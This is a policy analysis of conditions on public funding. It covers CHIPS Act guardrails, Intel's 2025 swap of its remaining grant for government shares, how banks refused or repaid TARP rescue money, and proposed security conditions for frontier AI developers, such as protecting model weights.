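Some of the factories might also have gone ahead without an award, which would have made demanding terms easier to accept. Samsung announced its Taylor factory in November 2021, nine months before the CHIPS Act became law. But companies may have made such plans because they expected a subsidy. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found that American chip companies began hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021.

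### Who didn't get a final award

Another 12 companies, including Wolfspeed, Bosch and Microchip Technology, signed preliminary terms but had no final award by June 2026. The preliminary terms did not commit Commerce to provide money, because it still had to complete its checks on each company.

The Congressional Research Service treats these 12 as still waiting, so counting them as refusals would be a mistake. It gives no reason for any individual case and doesn't identify any company that withdrew or declined an award because of the guardrails.

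Another possible explanation is that some of the 12 companies ran out of time. Commerce announced all 19 final awards before President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Five of the 12 had signed preliminary terms only that month, including Coherent for one of its two sites. In March, Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act, and his administration set out to renegotiate existing awards.

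Profit sharing can't explain most of these cases either. Only Wolfspeed, Bosch and Microchip Technology had been offered more than the $150 million threshold for profit sharing. The 12 companies had been offered about $1.6 billion in total, almost half of it for Wolfspeed. That total is less than 5 percent of what the 19 successful companies received.

These figures also leave out any companies that read the conditions and never applied.

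### Whether Commerce has used a clawback

Commerce is not known to have used either clawback. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced. Intel's terms changed in 2025 through a negotiated deal that gave the government shares in the company, not through a clawback.

Commerce predicted in 2023 that it would rarely need to recover money, because the threat of repayment and damage to a company's reputation would deter violations. The record so far is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence because the oldest award dates from September 2024 and a new chip plant takes several years to bring into operation. Commerce may also have investigated a company and settled the matter with a private mitigation agreement, without reducing its award.

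Commerce is much more likely to discover a forbidden factory than forbidden research. A chip plant needs a large building and expensive equipment, and NIST expected the trade press to report any expansion in China. But companies can share know-how in a meeting or a set of files, and outsiders may never find out. Commerce can require a recipient to answer questions about a suspected project within three business days, but it first needs a reason to suspect one.

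## Intel's release from CHIPS Act conditions in 2025

In August 2025 the Commerce Department freed Intel from most of the conditions on its CHIPS Act award, nine months after they had agreed to them. In return, Intel promised the government almost a tenth of its shares. Intel's announcement suggested that the clawbacks were also removed, but the guardrails on China remained.

### The award before August 2025

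The award was worth up to $7.865 billion. According to Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), $3.94 billion was for factories in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for a new factory in Ohio, $500 million for New Mexico and $65 million for workforce programmes.

Before each payment, Intel had to reach a project milestone and show invoices for what it had spent. Some payments for Ohio and one Arizona factory also depended on milestones involving customers. By August 2025 Intel had received about $2.2 billion and was still waiting for $5.7 billion.

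If Intel missed the deadline for finishing a factory, Commerce could recover some or all of what it had paid for that project. The limit was 20 percent if Commerce expected Intel to finish within a year of the deadline. If Intel abandoned a project, Commerce could demand all the money back for it. Commerce could also demand repayment if Intel seriously obstructed an audit.

Commerce could use audits to check how Intel spent the money. Auditors could see any records relevant to the projects, but Intel didn't have to show them its manufacturing recipes. Outside auditors also had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

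Intel had a separate award under Secure Enclave, a programme to expand trusted production of advanced chips for the US government. Intel (2024) described the award as a $3 billion contract, but the company reported the payments as $3.17 billion in its 2025 filings.

### Money for shares

On 7 August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump four days later and kept his job. The Commerce Department then proposed exchanging the unpaid grants for shares. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, quotes Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he couldn't predict the consequences. The board's minutes recorded that the proposed economic terms were not "attractive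 to the company", but the board approved the deal two days later.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 25 August, a notice to investors, sets out the exchange:

| Government payment | Amount | Intel shares | Price per share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rest of the CHIPS award | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| **Total** | **$8.870 billion** | **433.3 million** | **$20.47** |

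Intel received the $5.695 billion when the deal closed on 27 August. It put the Secure Enclave shares into escrow with a third party, which releases them to Commerce as the payments arrive. Those payments still depend on Secure Enclave's own conditions.

The government added no money to what it had already awarded Intel, but the company got $5.7 billion at once without having to reach the remaining milestones. Intel's description of the deal as an $8.9 billion investment is therefore misleading, and so is Trump's statement that the United States paid nothing for the shares.

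According to Intel, the government has no board seat or information rights. It must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, though it can vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government.

Intel also gave Commerce a five-year warrant, which is a right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Commerce can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which runs its chip factories, falls below 51 percent.

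The warrant works like a funding condition. Intel's shares closed at $62.54 on 1 December 2026. At that price, if Intel gave up control of the foundry, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $15 billion, mostly at other shareholders' expense. But the warrant is little deterrent when the share price is below $20, which is when Intel might be most tempted to sell the foundry.

### What Commerce removed and what it kept

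Intel announced that the "existing claw-back and profit-sharing provisions" on the $2.2 billion it had already received would be eliminated, but its *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025) shows that this statement was too broad.

| Original condition | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before each payment | Removed |
| Share profits above a set level | Removed |
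| Follow the agreement's workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| File regular reports and admit auditors | Removed |
| Repay the money for an abandoned project | Removed |
| Repay money if a factory is late | Kept, but with a much easier test |
| Limit chip expansion in countries of concern | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with foreign entities of concern | Kept |
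| Don't spend the award abroad or on dividends and share buybacks | Kept |

Intel may still have to repay some or all of its CHIPS award if it breaks the guardrails, according to its *Form 8-K* of 29 August 2025. The expansion limit lasts until November 2034. Now that Commerce has paid the whole award, Intel has $7.9 billion at risk instead of $2.2 billion, but Commerce can no longer pressure Intel by withholding CHIPS payments.

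The clawback for late completion now has almost no force. The amendment defines completion as the date by which Intel has spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs across all its projects combined. To get the final payment, Intel had to certify that it had already spent that much, so it met the definition before the money arrived, whether or not any particular factory was finished. The CHIPS Act directs Commerce to recover money from late projects, which probably explains why the amendment kept the clause.

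Intel can also move money between projects, as long as no project receives more than $3 billion. For example, it could move Ohio's entire $1.5 billion to its Fab 62 factory in Arizona, raising that factory's share from $1.29 billion to $2.79 billion.

The new definition may have accidentally weakened other terms. Under the amendment, Commerce can act if Intel becomes a foreign entity of concern, but only until the completion date. Read literally, this means the power had expired by the time Intel was paid. However, Intel's filing lists restrictions on takeovers by such entities among the remaining terms.

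Commerce also gave up some ways to check on Intel's security. The amendment deleted a set of programme requirements, including one on prohibited equipment. It also let Intel claim the final payment without repeating the agreement's standard assurances, which covered information technology and cybersecurity. Intel still can't spend the award on banned telecom or surveillance equipment.

Commerce can still question Intel about a suspected breach of the guardrails. But it no longer receives the regular reports that might have raised suspicion, and its shares give it no information rights.

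### A public return for weaker leverage

Intel said the deal would create "permanency of capital". A company can't rely on a grant it might have to repay as fully as on money from selling shares. The more dependable funding helped Intel because it was short of cash and needed to spend heavily on factories.

The public could also gain much more from shares than from the old profit-sharing term, which covered the Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico projects and capped the government's share at 75 percent of what it had paid for them. Commerce could have received at most about $4.5 billion under that term, even if it had paid those awards in full. The whole stake was worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026).

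That figure includes escrowed shares that Commerce doesn't yet own. The shares Intel issued for the CHIPS money alone were worth about $17.2 billion. The return is also unrealized, and the stake has lost 56 percent of its value since Intel's share price peaked on 30 June.

Under the milestones, Intel earned money by building particular plants in the United States. As a shareholder, the government gains whenever Intel becomes more valuable, even if the increase comes from cancelling one of those plants, so a rising share price doesn't show that the government got the factories it wanted. Commerce's promise to vote with the board also makes it hard for the government to use its shares to object.

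Intel warned its investors about several other costs:

- The government bought its shares below the market price, which reduced the value of everyone else's.
- Other public bodies might refuse Intel grants in future or ask for shares in return.
- Foreign governments might impose new restrictions on a company partly owned by the United States. Intel made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue abroad.
- The government's stake might put off companies that would otherwise make deals with Intel.

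The government's stake may also limit Intel's ability to challenge patents. In March 2026, the head of the US patent office said that partial government ownership can disqualify a company from challenging patents before the office's appeal board. His decision concerned a company linked to the Chinese government, but patent owners may try to use the same argument against Intel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intel's Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* (2026).

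### Whether Commerce could demand shares

An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Tan, Intel's directors and Commerce in March 2026. He claims the stake is illegal and the board "caved to the government's extortion". Commerce moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

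SiliconANGLE's *Intel warns of potential business risks related to US government’s investment* (2025) noted that lawyers had doubted the government's authority from the start. Commerce relies on wording in the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into transactions "as may be necessary". It used the same flexible power for the original agreement, which helps its case. But the power to set the terms of an award doesn't obviously include the power to demand something in return for an award already made. Intel told investors that a court or Congress might later find the deal unauthorised or void.

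Intel now defends the deal as legal. Its lawyers also say the board did not simply give in but won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The court has scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026.

### After the deal

The government, Intel's largest shareholder, holds a formally passive stake, but Intel still consults it. Before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Tan called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Lutnick approved, and the government didn't buy any of the new shares. Part of the money was for the Ohio factory, which was behind schedule. It is unclear whether Intel would have gone ahead if Lutnick had objected.

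Secure Enclave payments have been slower. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* reports that about 24 million shares left escrow in the nine months to 26 September 2026. At $20 a share, that implies payments of about $480 million, or 15 percent of the total.

The administration has made similar ownership deals, worth over $50 billion in total, with more than 20 large American companies, according to a WP Intelligence count cited in Dagens PS's *Ge Trump 10 procent*. The count covers ownership deals in general, so it doesn't show how many other companies exchanged shares for release from grant conditions.

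### Why both sides could reopen the terms

Intel's importance to the government made Commerce's threat to claw back funding less credible. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and makes the most advanced logic chips in the United States. Demanding hundreds of millions of dollars because the Ohio factory was late would have weakened the company Commerce was trying to strengthen. Intel could reasonably expect leniency, much as a rural carrier can after replacing most of its Huawei radios.

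Commerce had leverage of its own, because Intel needed the unpaid $5.7 billion. Commerce could not change the original agreement without Intel's signature, but this gave Intel limited protection, since refusing the new terms could have led to a dispute over the money and further attacks from the president. Refusing was also harder than declining a grant in 2024 would have been, because by August 2025 Intel had planned factories around the funding.

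Other companies may now consider this risk before accepting public money. Suppose the hypothetical component maker is worth $50 million and fears that the government will later demand a tenth of it, worth $5 million, for nothing. It expected a surplus of $1.4 million from the grant, so a 28 percent chance of such a demand would be enough to make it refuse the grant.

The new agreement has a similar weakness. If Intel's eligibility for Secure Enclave payments ends before it has received all the money, Commerce gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free, whatever the reason for the shortfall. If Commerce paid nothing, it would get 79.4 million shares for free instead of paying $3.17 billion for 158.7 million. Below a share price of $40, not paying would be the better financial deal for the government. Commerce would also give up trusted chips for defence, so it has a strong reason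 to pay, but Intel has little protection under the contract if Commerce's priorities change.

The guardrails probably survived because Congress had written them into the CHIPS Act. Commerce agreed to release Intel only as far as the law allowed, and it could not waive the Act's ban on sharing sensitive technology. A funder that wants a condition to outlast a change of government should therefore put it in the statute. The statute also needs to define the important terms, because Congress required a clawback for late projects, but Commerce and Intel made it nearly useless by changing the meaning of "completion".

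## Banks that refused or repaid rescue money in 2008 and 2009

In 2008 and 2009, the US Treasury gave banks capital to try to stop a financial collapse. The rescue was not a security programme, but it left records that the security programmes lack. Researchers could see which banks the Treasury approved, which of those turned the money down, and when the others repaid it. Congress also tightened the terms after many banks had joined, which gives some idea of what happens when a funder changes the terms partway through.

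### What banks received and what they gave up

In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion rescue fund. Its main scheme for banks, the Capital Purchase Program, put $204.9 billion into 707 institutions, according to *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam 2021). The Treasury mostly bought preferred shares, which paid a fixed dividend ahead of ordinary shareholders and carried no vote. It would generally buy shares worth 1 to 3 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

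A bank with $10 billion of risk-weighted assets that took the maximum, $300 million, would owe the Treasury $15 million a year in dividends for five years and $27 million a year after that. It would also give the Treasury ten-year warrants to buy $45 million of its ordinary shares, so that taxpayers would gain if the share price rose. For the first three years it would need the Treasury's permission to raise its ordinary dividend or buy back shares. If it missed six quarterly dividend payments, the Treasury could put two directors on its board.

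TARP money was cheap for banks. Calomiris and Khan (2015) point out in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, charged the investment bank Goldman Sachs a 10 percent dividend in September 2008 and took far more warrants than the government did under TARP. They also cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the first $247 billion of TARP money for banks included a $64 billion subsidy, or about 26 cents per dollar.

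Banks paid similar dividends on the rescue money whatever their condition, so riskier banks got a larger subsidy relative to what the market would have charged, according to Flanagan and Purnanandam (2020). A strong bank that could raise capital privately on decent terms had less to gain. Even without the limits on pay, the offer therefore appealed most to riskier banks.

At first, those limits applied only to a bank's five highest-paid executives and mainly restricted "golden parachutes", the large payments some executives get when they leave. The Treasury believed stricter limits might discourage banks from joining. It also let banks keep paying their existing dividends to ordinary shareholders, reportedly because it wanted every large bank to join, including those that didn't need help.

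### The February 2009 law

By the end of 2008, 213 institutions had taken about $187.5 billion, more than nine-tenths of all the money the programme would invest. On 4 February 2009 the new Obama administration announced stricter pay rules for firms that joined in future, according to *Troubled Assets Relief Program* (Flume and Clark, 2009). Nine days later Congress passed an economic stimulus bill that imposed new pay limits on all institutions that "have received or will receive" TARP money, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's client memo, *Overview of the Executive Compensation Provisions of the American Recovery and Reinvestment* (2009).

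The law limited bonuses and other incentive pay to one-third of an executive's total pay, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), which monitored the rescue. An executive with a $1 million salary and a $4 million bonus could have received a bonus of at most $500,000, reducing her total pay from $5 million to $1.5 million unless the bank raised her salary. The limit could apply even if her bank had joined the rescue in November under the old terms.

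The same law made it easier to leave the program by removing a requirement in the original contracts. Before, a bank that wanted to repay within three years first had to sell new shares worth at least a quarter of the government's investment, which would be $75 million for our hypothetical bank. A rise in repayments after February therefore can't by itself show that the pay limits drove banks out.

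Many of the largest banks repaid their rescue money quickly. Five, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, repaid a combined $50 billion in June 2009, and Bank of America and Wells Fargo repaid another $50 billion in December. By then these seven banks had returned almost half of what the programme invested. Calomiris and Khan put total repayments by the end of 2009 at only $70.7 billion, which seems to leave out the December repayments.

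Regulators still had a say in which banks could leave the programme. In November 2009 the Federal Reserve told the large banks still in it that they might be allowed to repay if they raised at least $1 of new ordinary shares for every $2 they returned, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by the programme's special inspector general. A bank returning $25 billion would have had to raise $12.5 billion. A bank could therefore object to the pay limits but be unable to leave, and it would look the same in the data as a bank that was happy to stay.

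### Which approved banks refused

In a 2012 study, Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch examined 263 publicly traded banks that the Treasury had approved for rescue money and found that 35 of them, or 13 percent, turned it down, according to Hayward (2012), writing for Carter's university. The banks that refused tended to pay their chief executives more than the banks that accepted did. Hayward doesn't give the size of the pay difference or say what the researchers controlled for.

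Even if the pay limits caused all 35 refusals, they drove away no more than 13 percent of the approved banks in the study. But the sample leaves out banks that never applied. According to Lawson and Kulam, Treasury officials knew that the tougher limits were keeping smaller banks from applying, even though those banks paid their executives less. The limits therefore probably put off more banks than the 35 that refused after approval.

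The banks that refused the money later lent about as much as those that accepted it, and had similar capital ratios. The researchers concluded that the pay limits "led to a more efficient allocation of the TARP funds", according to the University of Utah's *New study finds TARP recipients succeed despite exec pay limits*. On this reading, the limits helped the funder because the banks that dropped out could mostly manage without the money.

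That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A bank healthy enough to refuse the money would probably have done well under any pay rules. Carter herself said, "we don't know exactly why these banks refused the funds". Executive turnover was higher at the banks that took the money, which suggests executives had personal reasons to worry about accepting it. It could also mean that troubled banks replace their managers more often.

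Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, studied both refusals and repayments. They found that strong banks opted out, and that concerns about executive pay led banks both to reject the money and to leave the programme. They also found that the money went to banks whose failure could have damaged the wider financial system and for which financial distress would have been costly, but that these banks had sound loans and other assets and were not the weakest.

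### Which banks repaid early

*Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) compares the banks that left the program in 2009 with those that stayed. Fifty-two publicly traded banks left that year, according to Wilson's page *Research on Bank Bailouts and the Financial Crisis of 2008*. In the published paper, banks were significantly more likely to leave early if they had paid their chief executives highly in 2008, were larger or more profitable, had more capital or fewer troubled loans, or raised private capital in 2009.

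However, the summary on Wilson's page, which lists the paper as forthcoming, gives a different result for pay. It says that chief executives earned significantly more at the banks that left, but that this link lost statistical significance once the analysis controlled for other factors.

The difference matters because large banks usually pay their chief executives more and can raise capital more easily. If large banks left early because they could raise the money to repay, the banks that left would have better-paid chief executives even if none of those executives cared about the pay limits. To isolate the effect of pay, researchers have to compare banks of similar size and health. The published version deserves more weight, but a result that changed between versions is weak evidence that the pay limits caused banks to leave.

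Financial health doesn't fully explain why banks repaid the money. The first eight recipients, which got $165 billion of the $245 billion that TARP gave to banks, had weak capital at the end of 2008 compared with other recipients, according to Wilson's page. They all issued new ordinary shares in 2009 and repaid at least part of the money. They may have been eager enough to leave TARP to issue shares for that purpose, although regulators were also pressing several of them to raise capital.

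### Stigma and the fear of new terms

A bank might also refuse rescue money because accepting it makes the bank look weak. *Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which investors can't see how healthy a firm is, so they treat taking a bailout as a bad sign and become less willing to fund the firm. In the model, strong firms refuse the bailout, or take it and then avoid further financing, to show that they can manage alone.

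The effect can be expensive. If our hypothetical bank takes $300 million from the Treasury at 5 percent when private investors would want 10 percent, it saves $15 million a year, ignoring the warrants. Suppose it also borrows $5 billion from other lenders. If they take its decision to join as a sign of trouble and charge it 0.3 percentage points more, the extra interest cancels the saving. This cost is a reason to refuse the money, just as an audit or a pay limit is, even though no clause in the contract imposes it.

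The Treasury tried to prevent stigma by signing up nine of the largest banks together. It gave them $125 billion and described them all as healthy, so that investors couldn't use the list to identify weak banks. Banks complained of stigma anyway and pushed to leave early, according to HousingWire's *Inspector general regulators let banks exit TARP too early*. Their complaints are some evidence that stigma mattered, but executives would also find it easier to complain publicly about stigma than about limits on their own bonuses.

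Banks also had reason to fear further action by Congress, which had just rewritten the pay terms for banks that had already signed. The Treasury was still issuing new pay rules in June 2009. A bank that could accept the February limits might still have repaid to avoid later ones. In May 2009, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance listed several apparent benefits of repaying, including an end to the pay restrictions and less government influence over how the bank was run.

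It is hard to separate these explanations, because they often point to the same banks:

| Explanation | Banks most likely to refuse or leave | Why it is hard to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay limits | Those with highly paid executives | These are often large banks that can raise capital elsewhere |
| No need for the money | Those with plenty of capital and few bad loans | These banks may also dislike being mistaken for weak ones |
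| Stigma | Strong banks that investors might take for weak ones | Researchers can't easily observe what investors would have thought |
| Fear of new terms | Those most exposed to future rules | The fear grew out of the same law as the stricter pay limits |

With good financial data, researchers can partly separate the effect of pay limits from that of a bank's financial health by comparing similar banks. They can't use the same data to separate financial health from stigma, since both predict that strong banks will stay out of the program. They also can't easily separate dislike of the 2009 pay limits from fear of stricter ones, because the same executives had the most to lose from both.

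In 2010 Congress created the Small Business Lending Fund outside TARP, and 137 banks moved about $2.2 billion of rescue money into it. Participants were free of the 2009 pay limits, but the fund also charged banks lower dividends if they lent more to small businesses. Some would have moved for the cheaper money alone, so the transfers don't show how much the pay limits mattered.

### A cleaner test of one condition

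The best evidence that banks disliked a particular condition concerns the Treasury's right to appoint directors once a bank had missed enough dividend payments. *The Carrot and the Stick* (2024), a study in an economics journal, counted banks by the number of payments they missed and found a sharp break at five, just before the Treasury gained that right. If banks had missed payments only because they were short of cash, the number of banks should have fallen gradually from five missed payments to six and then seven.

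Our hypothetical bank owes $3.75 million each quarter. Banks that had missed five payments apparently often made the next one, when missing it would have put government directors on their boards. Banks with five missed payments and banks with six are probably similar in health and reputation, so differences in these are unlikely to explain such a sudden change. This makes the result more convincing than a comparison between banks that joined and banks that refused.

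The study also found that banks performed better and paid their chief executives less after the Treasury appointed directors. Managers may therefore have been protecting themselves more than their shareholders. But the study measures how far banks went to avoid a condition after taking the money, not how many refused the money because of it.

### What carries over to security funding

The people who decide whether to accept public money may lose personally from accepting it, even when their organisation gains. Our bank would save $15 million a year by joining, but its chief executive could lose $3.5 million of her own pay. The participation inequality includes only the firm's gains and losses, so it could predict that the bank will accept even when the person deciding has good reason to refuse. A security grant could create the same problem if it required executives to certify compliance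 personally or submit to background checks.

Changing the terms after a recipient has accepted can also damage a programme, though the damage would probably take a different form in security funding. A bank can repay its capital and leave, but a company that has spent a grant on rebuilding its network can't easily return the work and may not have the cash to repay the grant. If the company fears a change of terms like Intel's, refusing at the start is safer. A security programme might therefore have more refusals and fewer early exits than the bank rescue did.

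Bayazitova and Shivdasani found that receiving the capital did little to reassure investors about a bank's health, while the later stress tests of the major banks did much more. Similarly, customers may have more reason to trust a company that has passed a demanding outside security test than one that has only won a security grant.

The reassuring finding about the banks that refused is much less likely to apply to security grants. The programme supplied capital, and a strong bank that refused it already had capital or could raise it. A rich, profitable company can still have poor security, so its refusal of a security grant doesn't show that it is well protected.

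The 13 percent refusal rate also doesn't apply to security funding. Banks were deciding during a financial crisis, when turning down capital could be dangerous, and the conditions they objected to concerned pay, not inspectors or access to secrets. Calomiris and Khan write that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson "effectively forced" the largest banks to take part, so the acceptance by all nine is weak evidence that they found the terms attractive.

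## Proposed security conditions for AI developers

As of December 2026, no public programme appears to pay frontier AI developers to harden their own security. Several proposals would instead offer them benefits such as faster building permits or government contracts in return for security commitments. Much of the concern is about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

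### What the government pays for now

Four frontier AI developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That money buys AI services for the military. The companies can spend their profits on security, but being paid does not oblige them to.

The annual defence acts have mostly produced guidance. The act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon-wide AI security policy, with standards and best practices, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). It also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare, a national-security law site.

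The Senate's version of the next act comes slightly closer to paying developers. It would create grants to help small businesses and "nontraditional contractors" pay for a mid-level certificate under the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. A frontier developer that is new to defence work might qualify, depending on the final definition of "nontraditional contractors". But the certificate covers systems that hold sensitive defence information, and a developer may keep its weights on different servers.

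Congress could still add a larger programme. The Senate failed to open debate on the bill in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to attach chip export limits to it at the start of December. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

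### AI conditions in existing grants

Federal agencies rarely attach AI conditions of any kind to their grants. For *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs) from Grants.gov. They started with 80,246 listings, removed defence and intelligence agencies among others, and ended up with 40,514 full notices from 2009 to 2024. They searched these for terms such as "machine learning" and "model weight", read the 633 notices that matched, and kept the 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it.

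Only nine of the 407, about 2 percent, set explicit conditions on AI. Some required disclosure. For example, a 2024 Energy Department programme asked applicants to describe their AI methods and say who would be responsible for them. Others discouraged or banned some uses of AI. A Library of Congress programme barred grantees from using generative AI to produce teaching materials. A 2018 Justice Department programme on human trafficking came closest to an audit condition by letting the agency require prototypes for outside auditing.

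The conditions the study describes concern how grantees build or use AI, and none would require a developer to protect its model weights. Since "model weight" was one of the search terms, the study would probably have found such a condition in any notice it collected. But agencies don't have to upload their full notices to Grants.gov, and two major research funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, are missing from the sample. The study also left out defence agencies, which are among the most likely to fund AI security. It is therefore much better evidence about ordinary civilian grants than about whether any AI security programme exists.

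Bateyko and Levy also describe what can happen when a funder fails to plan ahead. In 2023 the federal housing department paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing. Some housing officials then used them to watch tenants and find grounds for eviction. The department said the officials had broken no rules, and it could only ban automated surveillance in future grants. Similarly, an AI developer could use a security grant to buy software for catching spies among its staff, then use it to identify whistleblowers.

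The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* recommends that agencies attach more AI conditions to their grants, and cites Illinois, which has proposed disclosure rules and penalties for AI in state grants. The paper acknowledges that burdensome terms could deter qualified applicants.

### What developers would get in return

In its 2025 response to a White House request for ideas, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that the government create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI data centres that use at least 5 gigawatts of power. The government would speed up environmental permits, give builders priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines, and help finance new power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would have to make security commitments.

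IFP argues that developers underinvest in security because they are racing each other. A company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers might fall behind rivals that didn't. If strong security is a condition for building quickly, it no longer puts a company at a disadvantage.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new data centre would earn a developer $3 billion a year. Joining a zone would let the developer open it a year sooner, but the security measures would cost $1 billion and slow its researchers down, costing another $500 million. The developer would gain $1.5 billion by joining. It would break even if the zone saved six months. If the zone saved only three months, the extra earnings would be $750 million and the developer would stay out.

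The government would lose much of its leverage once the data centre opened, because it can't take back the time the developer saved. Commerce had a similar problem after it paid Intel's whole CHIPS award. IFP suggests putting some zones on federal land. This could help, because a lease can carry security terms for as long as it lasts. The government could also release its financing in stages.

A commitment limited to one site may leave the same weights exposed elsewhere. If a developer trains a model in a well-guarded zone and then copies it to an ordinary data centre to serve customers, a thief will target the data centre. The condition would have to apply wherever the developer keeps the weights, which makes it more expensive and extends it well beyond the site the government helped build.

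Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studied seven US security schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They used these to outline three ways of enforcing security standards for AI:

- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet the standards, whether or not they take public money.
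- The government could require developers to meet the standards before federal agencies use their models.
- Developers could set up an industry body that certifies its members.

They also describe a voluntary approach in which developers choose their own security measures and the government offers help such as threat intelligence, staff vetting and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in).

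The federal-use model is the most like a funding condition, because a developer can avoid it by giving up government business. It would extend FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. A developer can now offer agencies a model through an approved cloud without applying the full set of controls to the computers on which it builds the model. A thief could then steal the weights from the developer's own offices without touching the approved cloud.

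Mitch and colleagues expect the federal-use model to give only medium security. Very strict terms could discourage developers from selling to the government, and those that did sell might seek only the lowest level of approval. A law would cover every high-risk developer and could set a higher standard, but it would cost the industry more. They base this judgement on a comparison of schemes in other industries, since nobody has tried any of the three models on frontier developers.

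Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in May 2026 that the administration screen new frontier models before release and deny government contracts to companies whose models fail, according to CNA, a news outlet. The rules would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

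However, this review would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons development, and CNA's account does not mention the developer's own defences. A company could pass with a fairly harmless model whose weights any employee could copy. The review would help in deciding how much security a developer needs, because a model that can plan serious cyberattacks is more attractive to thieves, but it would not establish whether the developer has that security.

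Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a narrower bill in September 2026 that would require large AI contractors to give the Pentagon information about their security and report incidents. It would cover companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The bill was still before the Senate Armed Services Committee when that article appeared in October.

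| Proposal | What the developer gains | What it must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's compute zones | Faster permits, scarce equipment and power financing | Meet strict security standards | IFP names no inspector |
| RAND's federal-use model | Permission to supply federal agencies | Meet standards that depend on how sensitive the data is | An accredited outside assessor, then a federal office |
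| RAND's industry certification | A better reputation | Meet standards that the industry sets | An outside auditor, then an industry committee |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's review | Eligibility for government contracts | Submit models for testing before release | CAISI and a new enforcement office |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Eligibility for large Pentagon contracts | Disclose security practices and report incidents | The Pentagon receives the reports |

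CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that already tests some models under voluntary agreements.

### The existing legal baseline

A condition adds little burden if the law already requires the same thing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires incident reports. The European Union's AI Act imposes security and reporting duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, including American developers.

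Congress may soon add to these duties. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override state AI laws only where they are less strict. If it passes, a developer that refused a grant would still have some of the same duties, so it would have less reason to refuse.

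### Government access

Access to a model, a building, the staff and the security records serve different purposes, and a developer might accept one and refuse another.

| Access to | What officials can learn | A less intrusive way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons | Send it questions while it stays on the developer's servers |
| Facilities | Whether the locks and separate networks exist | Inspect agreed areas with an escort |
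| Staff | Whether people follow the written rules | Ask only about security |
| Security records | Who can reach the weights, and what has gone wrong before | Read them on site without taking copies |

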